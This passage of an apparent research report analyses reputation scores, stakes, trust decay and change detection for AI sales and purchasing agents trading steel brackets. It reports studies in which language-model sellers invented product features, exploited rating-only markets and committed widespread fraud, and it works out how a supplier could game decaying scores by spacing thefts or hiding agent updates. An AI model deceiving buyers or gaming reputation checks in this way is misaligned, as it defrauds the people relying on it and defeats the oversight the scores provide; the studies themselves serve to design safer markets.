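When buyers avoid suppliers with poor scores, they also stop gathering evidence about them. In another simulation, Chard and colleagues compared ways of choosing whom to deal with and measured how well the resulting scores exposed agents that always gave wrong answers. Their measure, F1, has a maximum of 1 and is lowered both by missing such agents and by falsely accusing others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, but fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score, because hardly anyone dealt with the suspects again and the evidence against them stopped growing. Such a filter still protects the buyers who use it, but a new supplier that has one early failure may never get the orders it needs to recover.

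### Records built on easy jobs

An agent can earn an excellent score by accepting only simple, low-risk work, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Compare two suppliers that have each completed 200 orders:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock brackets delivered correctly | 190 of 190 | 20 of 20 |
| Custom brackets delivered correctly | 5 of 10 | 162 of 180 |
| Beta score for all orders | 0.97 | 0.91 |
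| Beta score for custom orders only | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A manufacturer that needs custom brackets and looks only at the overall score would choose supplier A, which gets half of such orders wrong. This can happen even if both suppliers are honest, since A may have customers who want stock parts. But where buyers reward a high overall score, suppliers have a reason to turn away difficult orders.

Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a particular kind of work. The manufacturer would then ask for evidence about custom steel parts. But each category contains fewer reports. Supplier A's score for custom work comes from only ten orders, and a third supplier might have none.

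Reviewers would also have to describe jobs in the same way. ERC-8004 lets them choose their own labels, and Xiong and colleagues found that even reports with the same label could use different scales. Some reviewers who used the label "review" apparently gave marks out of five and others out of 100, so a 4 could mean very good or very bad.

Order size is easier to compare. Like small trial orders, 20 good reports on orders under $500 are weak evidence of how the sales agent would handle one for $40,000.

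## When a good record makes cheating pay

Buyers have some reason to rely on a good record even for orders larger than those it covers, because the record attracts orders that the seller may lose by cheating. This deters cheating only if the lost orders are worth more than the theft and the seller can't quickly win them back under another name.

### Why a record can keep a seller honest

The classical argument is about a seller that cares only about money.

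1. Buyers give more business to sellers with good records.
2. If a seller cheats, other buyers find out.
3. A seller that loses its good record cannot cheaply replace it.
4. The seller's future business is worth more to it than a single theft.
5. So the seller does best to deal honestly.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, made this argument precise. They assumed that no court enforces contracts, that buyers tell one another about every cheat and, in a footnote, that a cheat cannot return to the industry under a new name. They found that sellers still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because a seller that makes no profit on future orders loses nothing when those orders stop. Buyers who want honest service therefore have to pay more than it costs to provide.

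In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working paper behind a 1983 article, Shapiro calculated how high the price must be for cheating not to pay. It has to be at least *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀), where *c* is the cost of a good product, *c*₀ is the cost of the worst product a cheat could pass off as good, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice. Suppose a good bracket costs $4 to make, the worst costs $1, and interest is 1% a month. If buyers notice a bad bracket after a month, the price has to be at least $4.03. If cracks take a year to appear, it has to be about $4.38, because the seller can cheat for longer before its orders stop. Inspection lowers this premium over cost. If buyers reject anything that cost less than $3 to make, a cheat saves only $1 per bracket instead of $3, and the premium falls by two-thirds.

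Klein and Leffler's result also requires a limit on how much a cheat can sell before buyers notice. With interest at 5% a period, a cheat's extra sales must not exceed 20 times its honest sales. That is a safe assumption for a factory that ships poor goods, because its capacity limits its output. But capacity does not limit a supplier that never intends to ship anything, and its operator could run hundreds of copies of the sales agent to collect prepayments from many buyers within an hour.

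### Starting again under a new name

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, use the term whitewashing for discarding an identity to escape the consequences of bad behaviour. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled its effect on a market by pairing players at random in each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past conduct attached to each name.

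If names are permanent, players cooperate because others will punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take its payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer. The other players can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept this as "dues". The losses a cheat would face under a new name are enough to deter cheating, but honest newcomers face them too. If a tenth of the players are replaced in each round, the players gain about 5% less under this arrangement than if they had all cooperated.

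Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one that gives newcomers worse terms. Buyers therefore have a reason to treat new suppliers this way even if they believe nearly all of them are honest, because generous terms for newcomers would make cheating profitable for everyone else. A manufacturer might offer a new supplier only small orders, or pay it only after delivery.

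An entry fee also makes a new name expensive, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats keeps poor honest sellers out. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary issues each person one certificate for a given market, and cryptography hides the person's chosen pseudonym from the intermediary. Players distrust anyone without a certificate. Sales agents would have to be limited to one certificate per company, which again requires a trusted issuer that agents lack.

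### Comparing one theft with years of honest trade

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can protect its record or exploit it for profit. The record has a score, which measures how good the reviews are, and a depth, which measures how much recent evidence supports them. The volume, which is the value of the orders that buyers entrust to the seller, rises with both score and depth and is zero if either is zero.

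In each period the seller chooses between serving honestly and cheating once. If it is honest, it earns a margin on the volume and decides how much to spend on quality, and that spending affects its later score. If it cheats, it keeps a share of the volume, forfeits any stake (a deposit it loses if misconduct is proven) and pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market. It then continues under either a new identity with almost no record or its old identity with a lower score. A discount factor sets how much the seller values next period's money compared with today's.

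Suppose the bracket supplier handles $10,000 of orders a month from all its customers and earns a 5% margin, or $500. Its discount factor is 0.95, meaning a dollar next month is worth 95 cents today. A 5% chance each month that the business closes would have the same effect. Staying honest forever is worth $500 / (1 − 0.95), or $10,000. If the supplier instead collects payment and ships scrap, it keeps 80% of the month's volume, or $8,000.

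- **If the market bars the cheat for good**, cheating is worth $8,000 and honesty wins.
- **If the cheat returns under a new name after ten idle months**, with its full volume, its business is again worth $10,000, but it starts 11 months after the theft. The fresh start is therefore worth 0.95¹¹ × $10,000, or about $5,688, today. Cheating is worth $13,688 and wins easily.
- **If the cheat also forfeits a $4,000 stake**, cheating is worth $9,688 and honesty wins by $312. This ignores the cost of locking up the stake.

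Without a stake, honesty would be more profitable only if a supplier that cheated had to stay idle for at least 31 months. The manufacturer will rarely know how long a return takes, since that depends on how quickly other buyers trust a new name. A stake of more than $7,500 would deter the supplier even if it could return at full volume the next month. All these amounts grow in proportion to volume, so for $40,000 of orders a month the stake would have to exceed $30,000.

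The supplier's margin matters just as much. If purchasing agents bargain it down from 5% to 3%, honesty is worth only $6,000, and the supplier gains more by cheating for $8,000, even if the market then bars it permanently. A manufacturer that tells its agent to get the lowest possible price may remove the supplier's reason to be honest.

### How a better record raises the temptation

So far the volume has been fixed, but a better record brings more orders. This makes honesty more valuable, and it also increases the sum that the seller can steal. Gatta and colleagues ask which of the two grows faster. If each new report changes the record only slightly and there is no stake, temptation grows with the record when

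*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*)

where *θ* is the share of volume that a cheat can take, *f* is the margin and *β* is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of honest trade forever per dollar of volume. In the example above it is 1, which is more than 0.8, so a better record makes the supplier more inclined to be honest.

The opposite can happen with the values from one of Gatta and colleagues' numerical tests, where the cheat takes 70%, the margin is 6% and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting again costs 5% of the largest possible volume, and a new identity attracts only 1% of that volume. The table applies their formula to a seller whose largest possible volume is $10,000, assuming that its record barely changes from one period to the next.

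| | With $3,000 of orders | With $10,000 of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $1,800 | $6,000 |
| Amount taken by cheating | $2,100 | $7,000 |
| Cost of starting again | −$500 | −$500 |
| Value of the new identity | $54 | $54 |
| Total value of cheating | $1,654 | $6,554 |

The seller does better by staying honest when it has $3,000 of orders, but by cheating when it has $10,000. Cheating becomes the better choice at about $4,460, so buyers who had seen the seller handle only smaller volumes would have seen only honest behaviour. Preventing it from returning would not help, because at full volume the theft alone is worth more than staying honest. Both the third and fourth premises of the classical argument fail here.

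There is some evidence that human sellers with good records behave worse before they leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Some of these sellers may have cheated customers they no longer needed, while others may have neglected orders as their businesses failed. A seller that could sell its identity would have a reason to protect its record until it left, but the identity's new owner might have bought it to cheat customers.

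Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer, without assuming that records change slowly. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again than when it could keep its old identity with a lower score. This is because one theft barely lowers a score built on a long record. Under the Beta score, a supplier with 200 good reports still scores 0.99 after one theft. Registries should therefore void a record after proven fraud instead of averaging the fraud into the score.

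When recent evidence counted for more, the simple condition above became unreliable, and a better record could make cheating more tempting for some sellers and less tempting for others. The model's values are illustrative, not market measurements. The results show that a long honest record can precede a profitable theft, but not how often this happens.

### What a stake costs

A supplier can't buy steel with money it has deposited as a stake. Suppose tying up that money costs the supplier in the first example 2% of the stake each month. With a $4,000 stake, it loses $80 of its $500 monthly profit, so honesty is worth $8,400 instead of $10,000. Cheating, including the discounted fresh start, is now worth about $8,778, which again makes it more profitable than honesty. The stake would have to be about $4,500 to make honesty more profitable. The original $4,000 is enough only if the monthly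 cost stays below about 0.9%, or roughly 11% a year, and a small company might well pay more than that to borrow.

In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a larger stake makes a good record a stronger reason for honesty only if the cost of locking up each dollar is below 1 − *β*, which is 5% a month in the example. Above that limit, a larger stake can increase a high-volume seller's temptation to cheat, because it hurts honest trade more than it hurts cheating. They prove that in the slow-changing case this never turns an honest seller into a cheat, provided honest trade stays profitable. They leave open what happens if stakes become so large that they consume the whole margin. Paying interest on the stake would reduce the problem.

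Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never leads sellers that don't cheat to make more effort, and may lead them to make less, because each future order earns them less. A market should therefore require only as large a stake as it needs to prevent theft. They also find that sellers have less reason to try as their score rises, because they have less left to gain. But sellers have more reason to try as their record grows, because buyers then respond more strongly to the score.

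A stake deters cheating only to the extent that someone can prove the cheating. If the supplier has a 50% chance of cheating and keeping its $4,000 stake, the stake deters it no more than a certain loss of $2,000. The smallest stake that works in the example, ignoring the cost of locking up the money, then doubles from about $3,700 to $7,400. The two companies also have to agree on someone to hold the money and judge disputes.

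*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested a deposit tied to a single claim. Sellers run by GPT-4o could attach this deposit, called a "warrant", to a listing and would forfeit it if the goods were worse than advertised. A buyer who suspected this could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the challenge succeeded. The sellers exploited weaknesses in a market that relied on ratings alone, and warrants reduced their deception. The paper cites an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers that had the same result. The simulation checked product quality automatically, but a dispute over brackets may need a laboratory and an expert both companies accept.

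### Whether an AI agent responds to incentives

The seller in these models compares the value of honesty with the value of cheating and chooses whichever is worth more. A supplier's managers might do this, but the language model that writes its sales messages may not.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to a loss of reputation. The experimenters had language models write product listings against rivals. Although told to be honest, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. The experimenters then lowered a seller's reputation when buyers complained, which also reduced its sales. After each fall, the software added a short note to the model's context reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them.

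Every model tested invented much less under this arrangement. In a comparison group, the seller's reputation stayed high whatever it did, so the note never appeared and the inventions continued. A placebo note with the same timing did not explain the difference. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to make the models correct themselves in their reasoning. The penalty therefore worked when the software notified the model of a loss it had just incurred.

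This makes the operator crucial, because the note has to go into the seller's own software, and a dishonest operator can leave it out or tell the agent to ignore complaints. Incentives can still work even if the agent never responds to them, because an operator with $4,000 at stake has a reason to test its agent, choose a more reliable model and check promised delivery dates against stock. But the operator has to do this in advance, because an agent can make many bad deals before anyone at the company sees the first complaint.

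Buyers' agents also have to respond to records, or a good record brings no extra business. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 played experts and customers in markets where customers could not judge the service they needed. Over repeated dealings, the experts got away with widespread fraud, because customers seemed to choose mostly by price. Letting customers track an expert's past conduct improved matters only slightly. If the manufacturer wants suppliers to value their records, it may need a rule requiring its purchasing agent to consider them.

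### When the misconduct is a mistake

An honest supplier's agent may sell the same stock twice, as some agents did in BazaarBench. The supplier did not choose this, so the threat of a penalty could not have deterred it. Friedman and Resnick argue that a market has to punish honest mistakes anyway, because otherwise cheats would claim that their cheating was a mistake.

Yang and colleagues' penalty rule makes a different compromise. It ignores complaints up to a threshold set slightly above the rate that honest sellers receive, which was 7.5% in their simulation. A seller with a complaint rate of 6% loses nothing. Above the threshold, the penalty grows with the excess and is up to 4.6 times as severe for sellers with the best reputations. Yang and colleagues assumed that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller is a sign of more undetected cheating.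 They also assumed, rather than measured, how fast scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

Yang and colleagues report that the rule is robust against sellers who try to exploit the threshold. But it counts complaints regardless of how much money was lost. A supplier that fills 99 small orders correctly and steals $40,000 on the next has a complaint rate of about 1%, so the rule would not penalise it. A manufacturer placing large orders would need a separate penalty for large losses.

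Frequent mistakes also make stakes expensive for honest suppliers. If the supplier in the first example wrongly forfeits $4,000 in one month out of 50, it loses an average of $80 a month. This has the same effect as a 2% locking cost, and cheating becomes the better choice again. With one deal a month and the 15.4% failure rate that BazaarBench found under ordinary instructions, the expected loss would be $616 a month, more than the supplier's $500 profit. An honest supplier would have to improve its agent or leave the market.

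One solution is to make the supplier compensate the manufacturer for the actual loss after a mistake and forfeit its full stake only after proven fraud. The supplier then still has a reason to reduce errors, but doesn't lose $4,000 over a $300 delay. Fraud is hard to tell from error, though, when the same false delivery date could come from an instruction to lie or an outdated stock list. The supplier's logs might show which it was, so the manufacturer should make access to them in a dispute a condition of the deal.

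## Why evidence about an agent should lose weight with time

Tests, certificates, customer reports and logs describe how a sales agent behaved in the past, while the manufacturer wants to know how it will handle next month's order. The older the evidence, the more chances the supplier has had to change the agent. Many trust systems therefore discount evidence as it ages, which is called trust decay. The half-life is the time it takes for a piece of evidence to lose half its original weight.

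People use the word "decay" for four different things:

- A credential expires, as when a purchasing agent's daily mandate runs out. The issuer chose that moment in advance, and the agent may be exactly as it was the day before.
- A test result goes stale. It is still true of the agent that the tester examined, but the supplier may have replaced that agent.
- A buyer or a registry discounts old reports. This is a calculation, and whoever runs it could choose a different rate tomorrow.
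- The agent gets worse, perhaps because its operator has switched to a cheaper model.

Only the last of these is a fact about the agent. If a sales agent's score falls from 0.95 to 0.86 and no new report has come in, nobody has learned anything bad about it. An agent can also get much worse while its credentials are valid and its score is high.

### The argument from unannounced changes

Suppose the supplier's operator changes the sales agent without telling anyone, at a constant average rate of *λ* changes a day. Divide *t* days into *n* short steps. The chance of a change in any one step is about *λt*/*n*, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − *λt*/*n*)^*n*. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

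e^(−*λt*)

which is the chance that the agent is still the one the manufacturer observed. At a rate of 0.01 a day, or one change every 100 days on average, the chance is 74% after 30 days and 3% after a year. It halves every 69 days, because the half-life is ln 2 divided by *λ*.

To estimate how well the agent will perform, the manufacturer also needs to guess how well a changed agent would perform. If this sales agent has delivered 95% of orders correctly and the average agent in the market manages 85%, the estimate after 69 days is halfway between them, at 90%. It then continues to fall towards 85%, rather than towards zero. Even this estimate may be too low, since the changed agent still works for the same supplier and probably reads the same stock database.

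The same reasoning shows when a test is too old to be useful. Suppose 300 clean trials have convinced the manufacturer that an agent fails 1% of the time. Suppose also that a changed agent would fail 15.4% of the time, as sellers in the BazaarBench simulation did under ordinary instructions. After 69 days, the expected failure rate is 8.2%. If the manufacturer had run 30,000 trials and put the original rate at 0.01%, the expected rate would still be 7.7%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the agent has changed, so a small new test is more useful than a huge old one.

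Assuming a constant rate is only a convenience. If an operator updates its agent on the first of every month, evidence gathered on the tenth keeps its full value for about three weeks and then loses much of it at the next update. A buyer that knows the schedule should use it instead of a smooth curve.

### What the published rules do to a good record

The published rules differ on where a score should end up when no new evidence arrives. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lets it fall towards zero. The paper scores skills, which are add-ons that give an agent a new ability such as searching the web. Each score combines the publisher's identity, an analysis of the code, the skill's reception among users and its security record. The score is then multiplied by e^(−0.01*t*), where *t* is the number of days since the last update.

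Lowering a skill's score for going without updates makes some sense for neglected software, which accumulates unrepaired security holes. But it treats missing information as bad news. Bhardwaj sorts skills into levels by score and calls the lowest, below 0.25, "unsigned". A signed skill with a perfect score falls to this level after 139 days without an update, even though its signature is still valid.

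*ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives companies in a supply chain a score that drifts towards a neutral 0.5, more slowly for those with more verified dealings. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which describes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, shrinks the counts of good and bad reports by the same proportion. The score stays the same but has less evidence behind it. A buyer who sees only the score would not notice the change, but the next report will move the score more. If the counts behind a score of 0.95 have shrunk to a quarter, one bad report cuts it to 0.81, compared with 0.91 when the evidence was fresh.

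Scores in Cairn, the rating service built by Chard and colleagues, also move towards a neutral value, because reports have a half-life of three days. Suppose the bracket supplier has 20 fresh good reports and receives no more. They count as 10 after three days and as 5 after six. Over those six days, the plain Beta score falls from 21/22, or 0.95, to 6/7, or 0.86. Cairn's published score falls further, from 0.90 to 0.72, because it also accounts for the smaller amount of evidence.

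The table applies each rule to a score of 0.95 based on 20 good reports. It uses Bhardwaj's default rate and the settings from the simulation by Iftekhar and colleagues.

| Rule | After 6 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj: falls to zero | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Iftekhar and colleagues: drifts to 0.5, more slowly after many dealings | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Chard and colleagues: reports halve in weight every three days (plain Beta score) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
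| *Deliberative Curation*: score stays, evidence shrinks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If a manufacturer orders once a month, nothing would be left of the supplier's record on Cairn by the next order. Cairn would stop recommending the supplier within 12 days, because the confidence value for its score would fall below the default minimum of 0.3, but it would still answer a buyer that asked for the supplier by name. Three days is far too short for a supplier of steel brackets, though it may suit a web tool that thousands of agents call every hour.

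Buyers that store a copy of the score may rely on one that is out of date. In a simulation by Chard and colleagues, a stored score stayed the same until the next rating arrived, then dropped in a single step. They advise agents to treat a score as an observation with a date on it and to fetch it again before acting.

Letting the score drift towards a neutral value best fits the argument that agents change without notice, although 0.5 is arbitrary and the market average would be better. Cairn's plain Beta score also falls more slowly than that argument implies, because it gives old reports less weight but is still calculated as if they described the current agent. If agents changed often enough to justify a three-day half-life, the chance of still facing the same agent after six days would be one in four. The estimate should then be 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.61.

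### Expiry when the version changes

Mittal proposes that evidence about an agent should expire when the agent changes. If a provider replaces the model behind an agent card, all earlier evidence lapses and the agent needs new evidence. Claims also carry an expiry date, 30 days ahead in his example, in case nobody notices a change.

Under Bhardwaj's rule, an update has the opposite effect. It triggers a new assessment and restarts the clock, so it usually restores a faded score. Bhardwaj worries that attackers will find new holes in unchanged software, while Mittal worries that an agent will change without its description being updated. Both can happen to the sales agent, so an update is a reason to test it again, and the result should decide whether its score goes up or down.

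If a buyer can see every version change, Mittal's rule is better than any decay curve because it keeps evidence at full value until the agent changes. But if suppliers report their own versions, they can keep their records by hiding updates, which puts suppliers that announce them at a disadvantage. Hardware attestation would remove this disadvantage wherever it covers the part that changed. Elsewhere the manufacturer needs both Mittal's rule and a decay curve, with *λ* set to the rate of unannounced changes.

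### Fading certificates and random re-audits

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) combines decay with surprise tests. An agent takes three tests designed to make it fail, and its lowest result determines its tier, which limits how much money it can put at risk. After certification, the results shrink by a factor of e^(−*λt*), so the agent gradually drops to lower tiers unless it takes the tests again. The certificate is also void if a digest of the agent's architecture or weights (the numbers that make up its model) changes. Unless "architecture" includes the agent's instructions, an operator could keep the certificate after adding an instruction to cheat.

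Exponential decay is fastest at the start and then slows, so Baxi is mistaken in writing that it is "initially slow" but "accelerates". The daily fall is *λ*e^(−*λt*) of the starting score. At a rate of 0.01 per day, a score of 100 loses about 1 point on the first day, 0.5 on the 70th and 0.25 on the 140th. Each day's loss is the same percentage of the score that remains.

The tiers do produce something like the effect Baxi wanted. An agent that scores 0.90 in a tier that requires 0.80 keeps all its permissions for 11 days and loses the tier on the 12th. To make the score itself fall slowly at first, Baxi would need a different formula, such as e^(−*at*²), where *a* is a positive constant. This formula would suit agents that become more likely to change the longer they have gone without an update.

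Surprise audits follow a separate rule. At each time step, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−*μs*), where *s* is the time since the last audit and *μ* is higher for higher tiers. If a step is one day and *μ* is 0.01, the chance is about 1% on the first day, 2% on the second and 26% on the 30th. More than half of all agents would then face an audit within 12 days, and 99% within 30. If a step is instead one hour, with the same *μ* per day, half would face one within about two and a half days. Baxi specifies neither the step nor *μ*, so the design does not determine how often audits happen or what they cost. Nobody has yet tried the design, even in a simulation.

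A simpler way to choose a testing schedule is to use the formula for unannounced changes. If agents change at a rate of 0.01 a day and testers return every 90 days, the chance that an agent is still the one they tested averages 66% and falls to 41% just before the next test. Ninety days is roughly the longest gap that AIUC-1 allows. Monthly tests raise the average to 86%, at three times the cost. To keep the chance above 90% at all times, testers would have to return every ten days.

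### Nobody has measured the rate

All these calculations depend on *λ*, and the published values differ widely. Bhardwaj's half-life of 69 days is 23 times Cairn's. Bhardwaj justifies this figure with evidence that neglected open-source packages are significantly more likely to contain unpatched security holes after three to six months. This evidence supports a half-life measured in months, but not 69 days in particular, and it concerns neglected software rather than agents that their operators keep changing. Baxi and *Deliberative Curation* leave the rate for others to choose.

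Trust models have long handled changes in behaviour poorly. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) criticised earlier research for either ignoring such changes or dealing with them ad hoc. They analysed exponential decay mathematically, using a model in which a partner's behaviour depends on a hidden state that can change. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes a model that multiplies trust by a "forgetting factor" at each step. The designer chooses this factor. One published setting, 0.85, gives a half-life of just over four steps, which could mean four days or four months depending on how often the buyer deals with the seller.

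Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, criticised fixed discount factors because people have to tune them by hand, and proposed an update method that avoids this. A registry could also directly measure how often agents change. If it tracked the software versions of 40 attested agents for 90 days and saw 36 changes, the rate would be 36/3,600, or 0.01 changes per agent per day, with a plausible range of roughly 0.007 to 0.013. The count would miss changes that attestation does not cover.

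Until someone collects such data, a buyer should check whether its decision depends on which rate it uses. With Bhardwaj's half-life, the manufacturer has a 74% chance of meeting the same agent at its next monthly order, but with Cairn's the chance is 0.1%. If it would order $40,000 of brackets in the first case and refuse in the second, its decision depends on a made-up number, and a few fresh test requests would be more useful than a better formula.

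### Reliable suppliers that trade rarely

A supplier that makes custom parts for a few customers may go months without a new report. As its old reports lose weight, it starts to look like a newcomer, even if it has never failed. Buyers that require a high score then stop placing the orders that could restore its record.

Iftekhar and colleagues tested how often this happens to honest companies. They ran a 40-day simulation of 60 companies 30 times. Each company succeeded in 90% of its dealings, but the 20 newcomers averaged about one dealing every three days. When every score faded at the same rate, 36% of the newcomers ended below the trust threshold of 0.65. When companies with more dealings faded more slowly, the share fell to 17%. Companies that had dropped below the threshold found it no easier to recover.

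The slower fading comes from dividing the decay rate by 1 + 0.3*V*, where *V* is the number of verified dealings. Evidence about a company with no verified dealings has a half-life of 7 days, which rises to 49 days with 20 dealings and 423 days with 200. This may be reasonable for companies, whose habits change slowly, but it is a poor rule for agents, because an operator can replace the model behind a busy agent as easily as the one behind a quiet agent. A long record gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaved with its old model, but does not make it more likely that the agent still uses that model.

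Fast decay also gives fake reviewers an advantage. Under a three-day half-life, a supplier needs about 139 good reports a month to keep the equivalent of 20 fresh ones. Few honest parts suppliers fill that many orders. A dishonest one could buy that many fake reports for about 37 cents, since a fake rating on the Base blockchain costs $0.0027. A registry should therefore stop fake reports before it shortens its half-life.

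A buyer can avoid punishing quiet suppliers by keeping the old record and marking it as old. If a supplier's record is perfect but six months old, the manufacturer could send it a few test questions and a trial order, then return to normal terms once those go well. A supplier with no record would need a longer trial.

### Waiting out a bad record

Forgetting old reports also helps agents that have behaved badly. The sales agent with 8 good reports and 12 bad ones had a Beta score of 0.41. If its operator leaves it idle for two weeks under Cairn's half-life, its score rises to 0.47, and ten new good reports then raise it to 0.88.

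In simulations by Chard and colleagues, some agents answered correctly at first and then began to give wrong answers. Once Cairn had flagged such an agent, others mostly avoided it. As the bad reports about it lost weight, some agents tried it again, their complaints got it flagged once more, and the cycle repeated. Letting reports lose weight gives a repaired agent a fair chance to return, but it also exposes more customers to an agent that is still faulty.

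A supplier that waits long enough between thefts could avoid being flagged at all. Suppose it fills one order a day, receives a report on each, and steals every 21st payment. By the time it steals again, the report of the previous theft has lost more than 99% of its weight. The supplier's Beta score is then 0.85, the same to two decimal places as that of a supplier that never steals.

Iftekhar and colleagues discount suspicious praise but count bad evidence in full when it arrives. Good and bad scores then drift back to 0.5 in the same way, and bad scores fade fastest for companies with few dealings. Under their settings, a newcomer whose only deal is a failed one of the highest risk sees its score fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, then return to 0.48 after a month of inactivity. They did not test companies that alternate between honesty and cheating, or that return under a new identity.

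One remedy is to forget bad reports more slowly than good ones, but the gap between the two half-lives has to be small. The trust model in *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) already uses two forgetting factors of different sizes, so this is mathematically possible. When trade is steady, the total weight of each type of report is proportional to its frequency times its half-life. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, good reports make up 90% of the total weight if bad ones last twice as long. If good reports have a half-life of 3 days and bad ones 69 days, that share falls to 45%, and a reliable agent appears to fail more often than it succeeds. Remembering bad reports for longer also gives an offender more reason to abandon its identity.

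A better rule would depend on whom the evidence is about. A wrong delivery date caused by a weak model is evidence about the agent, and it loses much of its relevance when the supplier replaces that model. Proven fraud is evidence about the company behind the agent, which can give its next agent the same instructions. Reports of mistakes should therefore lose weight about as fast as agents change, while proven fraud should stay on the company's record for years, perhaps until the company has new owners. This works only if the registry ties agents to verified companies and somebody can tell fraud from error.

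### How language models forgive a partner

A purchasing agent that remembers earlier deals may read notes about the supplier's past without using a formula to weight them. How much the notes affect its decisions then depends on its language model. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how six models weigh such notes in a survival game.

Four agents must escape a room that opens with a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one puzzle and can see who has endorsed an answer to the other puzzles, but not the answers themselves. In every round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check a puzzle by solving it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins.

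One model controlled three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth, including when it gave wrong answers. Chen counted how often the model's agents paid to check a puzzle, then compared this with how often they did so without any memory of earlier games. If memory of a reliable partner reduced the checking, Chen treated the reduction as trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable partner | Fall |
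|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |

The falls for the first four models are statistically significant. Chen's results table also marks the fall for GPT-5.4-mini as significant, but according to the paper's statistical appendix it is not.

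When the partner failed twice after three reliable games, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks a game and Sonnet to 2.9. A single failure in the first game also had a lasting effect on most models. Over the next ten games, in which the partner made no mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did without memory, and Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up between their two levels in the table. Sonnet made 2.2 checks a game whether or not the partner had failed. After the failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at the partner's puzzle, while the Claude models spread theirs across the whole team.

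The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle when the partner had failed in the first two games, but 24% when the failures came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures make suspicion last much longer. But both models made almost the same total number of checks under either schedule, so clustering changed which puzzles they checked.

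Exponential decay would produce the opposite result, since a failure in the fifth game is more recent and should count for more. The result also fits badly with the argument from unannounced changes, because two failures in a row followed by a long clean run could mean that an operator released a faulty version and then repaired it, while failures further apart suggest a fault that is still there. Chen's explanation is that the models carry a compressed story about their partner, and two failures in a row make that story more convincing.

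The experiment differs greatly from a bracket purchase. The partner had no reason to cheat and followed a fixed script, everyone wanted the same outcome, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the reliable-partner condition only five times. There were also no idle periods between games, so the results cannot show whether a model discounts six-month-old evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, had the lowest score in every condition, and in the games with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. That result depends on a rule that kills agents for hesitating, whereas a manufacturer can usually wait a day for its brackets.

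Models differ in how they discount old evidence, which gives the manufacturer a reason not to leave this to its purchasing agent. Ordinary software can apply a stated half-life to the supplier's record and give the model the result, along with the number of reports behind it and their dates. The manufacturer can then replace the model without changing how quickly old reports about a supplier lose weight.

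## Detecting that an agent has changed

Discounting old evidence protects a buyer from changes it cannot see, but it also penalises suppliers whose agents have stayed the same. A buyer that could detect changes would only need to discount its evidence after a change.

A behavioural change is a real change in how an agent acts, whatever its cause. Suppose the sales agent's orders arrived on time for a year, but the last three came late. The agent may have changed, the manufacturer may have been unlucky, or the steel mill may be delivering late to all its customers.

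### Why an agent's results get worse

The manufacturer needs to know the cause because each one calls for a different response.

| Cause | How it tends to look to the buyer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Sudden, often with a new writing style | Test the agent again |
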